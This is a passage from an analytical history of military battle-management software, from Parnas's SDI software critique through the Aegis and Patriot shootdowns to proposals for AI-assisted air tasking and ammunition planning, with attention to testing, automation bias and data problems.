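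2. **An unpredictable network.** Attackers may jam links or destroy satellites, so nobody knows which parts of the defence will be working. Parnas had seen software cope with lost components only where failures were rare, independent and familiar from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines.
3. **No realistic test.** Even minor changes to aircraft software need flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and errors still appear in combat. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to test a missile defence.
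4. **No time for repairs.** The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people wrote debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks. A missile war would be over in an hour or so, with little chance for people to step in.
5. **Fixed deadlines with an unknown workload.** Designers often build a schedule for the worst case into a program. Here the workload depends on what the enemy sends, so they cannot work out the worst case.
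6. **Size and constant change.** The software would be larger than any before it, and would connect many sensors and weapons whose own programs different teams could change independently.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever believe "with any confidence" that the system would work. In his view, the software might work the first time, but nobody would have a good reason to think so before the attack.

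He also rejected the obvious technical solutions. He thought expert systems were worse than ordinary programs because developers add a rule each time they find a case that the old rules miss, until nobody can predict what the program will do. For SDI in particular, he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would have left programmers with no expert whose rules they could write down. He had seen mathematical proofs of correctness only for programs of well under 500 lines.

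*Computing for SDI* (JMC 1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replies that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, and researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. But Parnas's second objection does not depend on a program's size. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification for a missile defence would contain guesses about the enemy. A verified program will still shoot at decoys if the guess about them is wrong.

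### The Eastport group's decentralised design

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, agreed with Parnas that software of this size would contain errors and that neither AI nor proofs would be sufficient. It also found the designs it had seen from SDI's contractors infeasible. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an afterthought that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. The group still thought that engineers could develop the software within several years if SDI chose a design that made the programming easier.

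Its preferred design was a hierarchy of small "battle groups", each with a few satellites carrying sensors and weapons. Satellites a few hundred kilometres apart would exchange detailed tracks perhaps a hundred times a second. Each group would send only a summary up to commanders, who might see an update every second or so. Detailed tracks would be useful mainly to nearby satellites, because a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. Most of the defence could not reach missiles rising from any one place, so it would have no immediate use for their exact positions.

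Two satellites that choose targets independently may shoot at the same missile while another gets through. In the Eastport Study Group's preliminary simulations of the first minutes of an attack, such satellites needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought the simpler software was worth the extra shots, because more sensors and weapons can be bought, while software that is too complex may never work, however much is spent on it.

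The panel also used the independence of the battle groups to answer concerns about testing. Nobody has tested a full nuclear attack either, but if a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80 per cent of such missiles to work, since one failure does not normally cause another. Engineers could test one battle group in the same way and infer how the whole defence would perform. The panel also wanted different companies to build different groups, so that the groups would be less likely to contain the same errors.

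The argument depends on whether the groups would fail independently. If each of 100 groups has a 10 per cent chance of failing, 90 will work on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more groups fail is less than one in a million. If the groups can only fail all at once, from a shared cause, the average is still 90, but there is a 10 per cent chance of having no defence. Tests of a single group cannot distinguish these cases. Using several suppliers reduces the risk from programming errors, but a new kind of decoy could fool every group at once.

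*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that critics imagined a single program running on a central computer. That objection does not apply to Parnas, who had described a network of computers from the start. Distributing the system across many computers helps only to the extent that they fail independently.

The Eastport Study Group conceded that some coordination had to remain. While the warheads coast through space, the defence should work out where they will land and shoot down some of those in any heavy concentration before it overwhelms the last line of interceptors. This would substantially reduce the number of warheads getting through, but the group admitted that it would be difficult to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulation. Parnas's objection started from the fact that a simulated attack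 contains only the decoys and tactics that its programmers put into it.

### A defence that need not be perfect

Parnas judged the software against Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but SDI's managers had a more modest goal. They told the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's advisory body on technology, that they had never promised a leakproof shield, as its report *SDI* (1988) records. The first version was meant to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve.

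Even a small defence can be useful if it picks what to defend. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, such as missile silos. Half of the targets face one warhead each and half face three, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them at random, each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, so the expected number of surviving targets is

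500 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.5³ ≈ 312

If it first covers every target that faces a single warhead, it saves 500 targets with 500 interceptors. The other 500 interceptors, used three to a target, save 166 more. The total is 666 targets, more than twice as many with the same weapons.

However, this requires the kind of wide-area coordination that is hardest to test, as well as sensors that can tell warheads from decoys. Without the coordination software, the defence falls back towards 312.

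The argument from uncertainty is stronger. An untested system can deter to some extent, because a Soviet planner who does not know whether the defence works has to allow for the possibility that it does. But it would be reckless for the United States to give up other defences for a system that might not work. Parnas's argument therefore rules out relying on the shield, but not using it to complicate an attack. Whether that smaller benefit was worth the money depends on what the Soviet Union would have done in response.

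### The Office of Technology Assessment's findings

Congress had asked specifically whether engineers could meet SDI's software needs. The study's advisory panel included Parnas, Charles Seitz of the Eastport group, and Charles Zraket, who had co-written the 1950s paper on SAGE. The agency alone was responsible for the conclusions.

The Office of Technology Assessment's view on the main question was close to Parnas's. It judged that there was a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. The reply that a defence need not be perfect does not address a failure of this size. A defence that lets through 30 per cent of the warheads instead of 20 per cent may still be useful, but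 one that should have stopped 80 per cent and stops only 8 per cent hardly reduces the attack.

The agency drew its evidence mainly from experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable, but only after extensive use and modification. The United States had written software for defending against warheads in the last stage of flight, but never for attacking missiles as they rose. Software that also covered the middle stage would probably be more complex than any in existence. The agency thought the system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and it expected no great improvement in software engineering soon.

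SDI's managers answered that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and Aegis without testing them completely. Both comparisons are limited. Minuteman missiles fly separately, so engineers can learn a lot about the force by testing single missiles. A ship's crew can practise with Aegis against real aircraft and target drones, and after a failure the Navy can correct the software on its other ships. The Office of Technology Assessment also judged Aegis too different from a full missile defence to serve as a model for developing one.

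It did not estimate the probability of failure, which nobody could have calculated from the evidence available. The United States never deployed the space-based defence, so its performance in battle could not settle the dispute.

### Which premises apply to other battle management systems

The lack of time for repairs is the premise most specific to missile defence. A ground war may last for months, and engineers can send out a correction within days, as they did for the radar. If a brigade's software mislabels farm lorries on Monday, the brigade can warn its officers by Tuesday. Having time for repairs also makes it less essential that everything work at first use, because an error in one brigade does not normally decide the whole war, although repairs come too late for the people killed by the first error.

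Whether people have time to step in depends on the task. They have too little when a ship is under missile attack, but a staff planning next week's supply convoys usually has enough, unless commanders flood an officer with proposals. Whether deadlines are fixed also depends on the task. A headquarters with too much data can leave some of it until later, but an air defence computer cannot.

Every battle management system faces unknown enemy behaviour, because an opponent gains by doing what the software does not expect. Its network is also unpredictable, since jamming and destroyed equipment are normal in war. Size and constant change cause problems for any system that connects many sensors, weapons and older programs. The Eastport design can limit the damage, because if each unit can keep working with its own data, a bad update or broken link need not stop the others.

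Ordinary systems are easier to test than missile defence, but only in some respects. In peacetime, the fleet at Pearl Harbor could find out whether the software crashed, whether it was fast enough, and whether its advice made sense to experienced officers, but not how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. The Eastport Study Group wanted SDI to spend heavily on "red teams", people who play the enemy and invent attacks. Any headquarters can also use red teams and repeat the exercise after each software update, although a red team can try only the tricks it thinks of.

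## Mistaken shootdowns and a missed missile, 1988 to 2003

Aegis and Patriot both saw combat within a few years of the dispute over missile defence software. The public rarely learns much about engagements that go well, but after the worst failures investigators questioned the crews and examined the computers. These cases therefore show in unusual detail how people and software worked together.

### Iran Air 655

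On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an F-14 fighter.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report, with comments from two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Aegis had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses on tape, so Fogarty's team could compare the data the computer held at each moment with what the crew remembered.

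The crew's first mistake was to identify the Airbus as an F-14. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. On the tapes, the Airbus sent only the Mode III code 6760. But the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100 on a separate indicator, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

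Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The indicator accepted replies only from a limited area, which the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, then did not move the area for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship.

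The track had a hostile label before the code appeared. American ships in the Gulf had orders to mark every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", whatever it was doing. Crowe thought that the captain, Will Rogers, would have had to treat the aircraft the same way even without the F-14 report. Crist said he would have the order corrected.

The crew also came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them. The table compares the Aegis tapes with some of the crew's recollections. Distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

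| Local time | Aegis tapes | A crew member's recollection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | 8,000 feet and descending |
| 10:22 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles | 10,300 feet at 22 miles |
| 10:23 | 11,000 feet at 15 miles | 7,700 feet at 15 miles |
| 10:24, before launch | About 12,000 feet, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |
| 10:24:43, first missile hits | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | 7,000 feet at 6 miles |

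Faulty memory explains part of the difference. The Airbus fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the missile hit it, and Fogarty concluded that one man misremembered that altitude as a reading from before the hit.

However, crew members also heard reports of falling altitude before the launch. Most came from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out data on a voice circuit whenever he found a gap. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had mixed up range and altitude or had called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes.

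The simpler explanation fits the numbers well. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. As it flew from 15 miles away to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to almost 13,000. Anyone who mistook the range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would have heard 15, 14, 13 and so on, a descent of 1,000 feet per mile.

Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45 and turned the firing key at 10:24:05, so the false reports had only about 20 seconds to influence him. His superiors disagreed about how much they affected his decision. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

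Rogers was also concerned because the aircraft was heading for his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and that the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civil distress frequency. An officer on Vincennes called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the nearby frigate Sides, some of the crew judged from the climb and the transponder code that it was a civil flight. Their captain also decided that it was no threat, but unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

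The false reports also reached the public. Vincennes reported later that day that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots (about 510 miles an hour). Crowe initially told the press that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his claims with Fogarty's findings. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

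### The displays and the reused track number

Vincennes had four large screens for its commanders, each 42 inches square. They showed a track's position, course, speed and label but could not show its current altitude. An operator had to select the track and read its altitude on a small display at his own console. Telling whether the aircraft was climbing meant comparing two readings taken some seconds apart.

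Rogers had selected the gunboats, so he depended on his air warfare adviser for the air picture. The adviser did not check the readout directly in front of him, and told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer into the adviser's seat and given that officer's usual job to someone less experienced, which Crist thought had removed a double check. The tapes show the less experienced officer repeatedly pressing "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

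Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether a track was ascending or descending. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens and a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. These changes would have made the correct data easier to see without giving the computer more authority.

Rogers later gave another explanation for the reports of a descent. Vincennes had first numbered the Airbus 4474. When Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474 without alerting anyone to the change. HMS Manchester then sent out a track numbered 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to Rogers's account in Dotterway (1992), *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis based partly on interviews with him, he asked what 4474 was doing, and an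 operator typed in the old number and got data on an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending.

The tapes support part of this. One operator selected the new 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that aircraft was flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Dotterway argues that the crew were describing two aircraft, based on the pattern of their recollections. Fogarty had found no track crossover problem, but by that he meant two aircraft with the same number on the link at the same time. His finding does not rule out someone typing in an old number.

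Timing is a bigger problem for Rogers's account. Aegis dropped the new 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, and Rogers was still hearing correct altitudes at about that time. The mix-up may have made someone think the aircraft was descending, but it does not easily explain the repeated reports in the last 20 seconds. In any case, a system that changes an aircraft's number while people are discussing it needs to alert them to the change.

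### What Aegis identified

Some later writers treat the shootdown as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

The inquiry does not support that claim. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. The first label in the system, "unknown, assumed enemy", followed from a standing order, and the second, "F-14", came from the crew.

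Aegis recorded the aircraft's position, climb and transponder code correctly, but the crew misread the data or failed to look at it. The data fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil air routes. The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, since Aegis gave the crew no advice about the aircraft's identity that they could have rejected.

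### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot missiles were fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, traced the failure to a small rounding error and explained how it grew.

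After Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next looks. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the missile is there, Patriot confirms the track and can engage, but if the prediction is too far off, the missile's echo falls outside the gate and the system loses track of the missile.

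The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form. It becomes 0.000110011001100..., which repeats for ever, as one third does in decimals. Patriot's registers had only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the number short. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places:

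stored value = 209,715 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0999999046

error per count ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in that time. The shift in the range gate is the missile's speed multiplied by the time error, and GAO gives these values:

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
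| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,680 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent. That took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

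A slow clock normally has little effect on a computer's measurement of the interval between two times, because both times contain almost the same error. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the errors had not cancelled because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

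The Army had designed Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, to make it harder for an enemy to locate. In the Gulf War it guarded fixed sites and ran for days. American commanders did not attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Army learned from their data that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of operation.

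Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit by simple proportion, but they did not. They assumed that other users were not running Patriot for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

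Engineers took five days to write the software fix, and the Army took ten more to deliver it. In a war that lasts several weeks, the time needed to find aircraft and trucks to carry a fix matters too.

Human approval could not have caught this error, because the software lost the Scud and gave the operator no proposal to reject. The formulas for wrong attacks and lost targets in the river example also leave out this kind of error, because they count only the targets that a system nominates.

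### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had given Patriot new software and a missile designed to hit ballistic missiles directly. Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reconstructed the event in a report released in 2004.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software based this on how the Tornado was flying, and an aircraft descending fast to land near a battery can look like a missile diving at it. The board found that the Army had set the classification criteria to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, making them much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

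The battery also queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply, and the board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to recognise generic threats, react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was about to change.

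A person approved this shot, and the crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. Human approval did not prevent the mistake because the software's label was almost the only evidence the crew had. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the label, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply, just as a missile does.

The next day an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, and destroyed the radar without hurting anyone. Pilots had begun to regard Patriot as a danger.

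On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, the system had reported a ballistic missile. It was a false track, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars placed too close together. Crews had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident. An officer at the battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", which was not an order to fire. But the battery's computer was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. White's aircraft happened to be in the missiles' path.

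In Scharre's account, people believed they still had a decision to make, but the mode setting had already determined what would happen when standby ended. Standby was a sensible precaution only as long as everyone remembered what that was.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. The task force judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles but found three shortcomings.

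The first problem was IFF. The task force found that Mode IV, the encrypted military version, had performed very poorly. Exercises had revealed the same weakness for years, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The second was that air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery might lack information about a track that another radar or a control aircraft already had. The third was that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. This suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but few Iraqi missiles came, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

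Much of the danger arose because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator told that the software classified aircraft correctly 99.99 per cent of the time would probably trust a warning far too much.

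Several batteries could also observe the same flight, each with its own chance of a mistake. At this error rate, a test against a few dozen aircraft would almost certainly reveal no mistakes. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in the war, which is few relative to the number of flights but many relative to nine missile engagements.

### Hawley on supervising a mostly reliable machine

After the shootdowns, the Army asked its research laboratory to study how crews used Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there who had worked on the system for many years, summarised the lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He concluded mainly that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that the Army had designed Patriot's procedures to rely on crews doing both.

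Boredom is part of why operators stop checking the software's labels, and experience with mostly correct labels makes the problem worse. If an operator checks 20 tracks per shift and the software mislabels one in 1,000, the operator will meet an error about once every 50 shifts. After seeing the other 999 labeled correctly, the operator may come to think checking is unnecessary, and may have less than a minute to catch the mislabeled one. Controlled studies of automation bias test this effect directly.

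Operators also get less practice doing the job by hand as automation takes over. Hawley argued that supervising automation therefore requires more expertise, since the operator has to understand both the air battle and how the software's picture of it can be wrong. The Army had tended to assume that automation reduced the expertise needed. Its training relied heavily on routine drills, in which a crew succeeds by carrying out the right steps quickly, and this can make crews quick to fire on false alarms.

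According to Hawley, test crews had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft well before 2003, but the Army had neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators to expect it. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had also encouraged people to trust it. The Army revised some procedures after 2003, but Hawley found that deeper changes to training were harder to sustain.

His findings apply most directly to the Tornado, where a crew accepted a wrong label. Telling operators to trust the machine less would not be a good general rule, though. The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the altitude on their consoles over the voices on the circuit. At Dhahran, the crew's attitude to Patriot's advice made no difference, but a warning to restart the computer at least every 20 hours would have helped. Operators need to know which outputs are measurements, which are guesses, and under what conditions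 each goes wrong. An altitude from a well-tested radar deserves more trust than a label the software has inferred from a flight path.

### Hazards in newer automated aids

Machine learning adds ways to fail that Aegis and Patriot did not have. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School examined AI aids for air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021). They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, looked for hazards at each step, and worked through three scenarios.

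In a ballistic missile scenario, operators may distrust the aid and fail to act on sound advice. In the study's ship defence scenario, training data that is faulty, out of date or irrelevant could lead the ship to fail to stop a hostile attack or to attack something that is not hostile. These outcomes occurred at Dhahran and in the Iran Air case, respectively, but a wrong example in training data is harder to find than a wrong line of code. In the third scenario, aids that serve different levels of command conflict. One may prioritise the defence of a whole region and another that of a local base, and a missile may get through if the software handles the conflict badly.

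Cruz and colleagues used a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to rate the hazards by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Such ratings help engineers decide what to fix first. The team based its ratings on imagined scenarios, so they do not measure how often real aids fail.

The study assigns its remedies to five phases of a system's life: refining the concept, developing the technology, building and demonstrating the system, producing it, and operating and supporting it. The earlier accidents show why the phase matters. A display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing is cheapest to add while engineers are designing the screens. An endurance test during development would have exposed Patriot's clock error, and the Army ran such a test after the war. But nobody could have set the criteria for Iraqi anti-radiation missiles,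 or trained crews on which false alarms to expect, without knowing where Patriot would fight. The people who operate and support the system have to do that work, and repeat it for each new war.

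## Planning flights and supplies, 1991 to 2026

Staffs that plan flights and supplies have hours or days, while a Patriot crew had about a minute. Most of their work is allocating aircraft, crews, tankers, trucks and shells to a list of jobs. Choosing the targets is a separate decision, and even a perfect allocation cannot correct a mistake in the target list. Allocation is easier to automate than target selection, because a program can check whether a cargo fits on a ship without any information about the enemy.

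### DART in the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States moved about 500,000 troops to the Gulf. Planners had to state each unit's weight, starting point and required arrival date, then check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time. Suppose a plan requires 60,000 tons of equipment in a Saudi port by day 30. If ten ships carry 5,000 tons each and have time for only one trip, the plan is 10,000 tons short. The planners can find more ships, fly some of the cargo or let a unit arrive late, but each change affects other units that need the same transport.

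The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) automated this check. According to Wikipedia's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the companies BBN and ISX showed officials an early version in July 1990. After a formal proposal that November, they built a working prototype within eight weeks. In January 1991, as the fighting began, they delivered it to US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for all the American forces. According to the same article, DART let planners quickly find out whether a plan was feasible, and some of its solutions surprised them.

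A US Department of Commerce report later stated that DART's use in the Gulf had repaid everything the government had invested in AI research over 30 years. A narrower version of the claim counts only DARPA's spending. Both are hard to check because the saving depends on what the deployment would have cost without DART, which can only be estimated. The prototype also arrived about five months after ships began carrying forces to Saudi Arabia, so it could improve only the later part of the move.

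### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

In a large air campaign, an air operations centre plans the flying one day at a time. Its main product is the air tasking order, the document that assigns every military flight in a theatre for one 24-hour period. American doctrine allows 72 hours to prepare it, in stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe in *Beyond Targeting*:

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Main output |
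| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive with the commander's aims and priorities |
| Target list | 60 to 36 | One ranked list of targets |
| Matching weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master attack plan, at about 24 hours |
| Order | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, special instructions and an airspace control order |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves |
| Assessment | During and after the flying | Mission reports and damage assessments for later target lists |

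A new cycle starts every day, so a centre is usually preparing about three future days while it runs the current one.

A hypothetical enemy radar guards a valley. In the guidance stage, the commander makes air defences in the north the top priority. Staffs at several headquarters then propose the radar and 300 other targets and agree on a ranking.

Planners next choose a weapon based on the target and the damage the commander wants. The Air Force calls this step weaponeering. Temporarily disabling a building takes a different weapon from destroying its contents. Because nobody knows which aircraft will be fit to fly in two days, squadrons usually promise a set number of flights with a standard load of weapons. If a strike on the radar requires something else, a planner has to contact the squadron and work out the details.

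Allocation combines these missions into one schedule. The aircraft attacking the radar may need fighters to escort them, another aircraft to jam enemy signals, a tanker to refuel them and a rescue crew on call. Other missions need the same support. If one tanker cannot serve two missions at 2 a.m., planners reschedule one, which may then lose its escort. They keep adjusting until the whole plan works. The task resembles weapon-target assignment, with crews, fuel and timing added.

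The order gives each flight its time, target, call sign, radio frequencies, refuelling point and identification codes. A wrong digit in an identification code can expose an aircraft to its own side's air defences. The special instructions explain procedures in ordinary prose, and the airspace control order sets out corridors, altitudes and restricted areas.

The Theater Battle Management Core System generates all three documents from the finished plan. Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s, and the Air Force first installed it at the Middle East operations centre in 2000 and 2001. The Air Force is developing a cloud-based replacement, KRADOS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several other new planning tools, but only KRADOS seemed to be working with live data in operations centres. Staffs have still done most target-list work in Excel and PowerPoint.

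The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War. Even when everything goes well, an aircraft hits a target three or four days after the commander gives guidance. This delay often frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A few aircraft wait on call for urgent targets, but they cannot hit dozens of planned targets that a commander suddenly wants struck the next day.

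### What software could take over

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose AI decision support for the air tasking cycle and for ammunition resupply. They acknowledge that these systems do not exist, so the benefits they describe are expected, not measured.

They think allocation is the part of the air tasking cycle best suited to algorithms. A program could work through all the knock-on effects of adding a late target and offer planners several ways to fit it in. They infer from a 2005 study at the Air Force Institute of Technology that allocation takes 12 to 18 hours. They expect software to produce a schedule in minutes, and people to review and revise it within a few hours. Software is also suited to writing the order, which consists of tedious detail in rigid formats. For the target list, software would mainly keep the information current and in one place.

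They leave weaponeering to experienced planners. Software could show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available, but they doubt it could reliably choose the weapon and plan the attack.

Even if the schedule could be produced instantly, much of the 72 hours would still be needed. The commander still has to decide what to achieve, and after the order comes out, ground crews have to load weapons while aircrews rest and study their routes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for reconsidering the timeline but do not give a new figure.

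Their other proposal is to use software for ammunition resupply, because faster artillery targeting uses up shells sooner. Resupply has four steps: forecasting how much ammunition units will need, collecting reports of what they have, writing the order and planning the deliveries. The Maven Smart System already holds the planned targets, so it could produce the forecast. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Say a battery reports 400 shells on Monday, fires 250 that night and has orders to fire 300 on Tuesday. By Monday's report it has 100 to spare, but it is actually 150 short. Software with current figures could keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve, and then propose routes for the trucks.

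### Data in spreadsheets and outdated lists

The two authors expect the software to be easier to obtain than the data, especially data about America's own forces. In one of their examples, a target requires four cruise missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. But the program can check whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile only if the squadron's records are in its database. Otherwise, someone has to ask the squadron.

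Squadrons, depots and transport companies keep many such facts in their own spreadsheets and slides, and worry that other people will misunderstand the data or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard the obstacle to sharing data as mainly bureaucratic. A Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and the defence secretary was still ordering the services to open up their data in January 2026. But the owners have reason to worry, because if ammunition reports are often wrong, connecting them to a planning program spreads the mistakes faster without correcting them.

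Keeping target lists in separate spreadsheets can also get people killed. Secrecy rules and poor communications often force headquarters to edit their own copies of the list. For example, an analyst might learn on Monday evening that families have moved into a warehouse, and transfer it from the target list to the no-strike list. A planner elsewhere, still using Monday morning's copy, might then assign an aircraft to the warehouse. Unless someone compares the lists again, the crew will bomb the families even if everyone after the planner does their job correctly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that an obsolete list can lead to civilian harm or attacks on friendly forces.

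A single shared list would solve the problem of old copies, but it would not help if nobody had noticed the families. One mistaken deletion from a shared no-strike list would also affect every planner at once. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, so an aircraft that attacks at the end of that day uses a list that closed 60 hours earlier. A shorter planning cycle could help, but the information would be more recent only if someone looked at the building again.

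### Risks of faster planning

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six risks, most of which apply to any AI decision support:

- People may think less critically when they leave more of the work to software. The research they cite found a correlation, so it is also possible that less critical thinkers use AI more.
- Automation bias may lead planners to accept a bad schedule.
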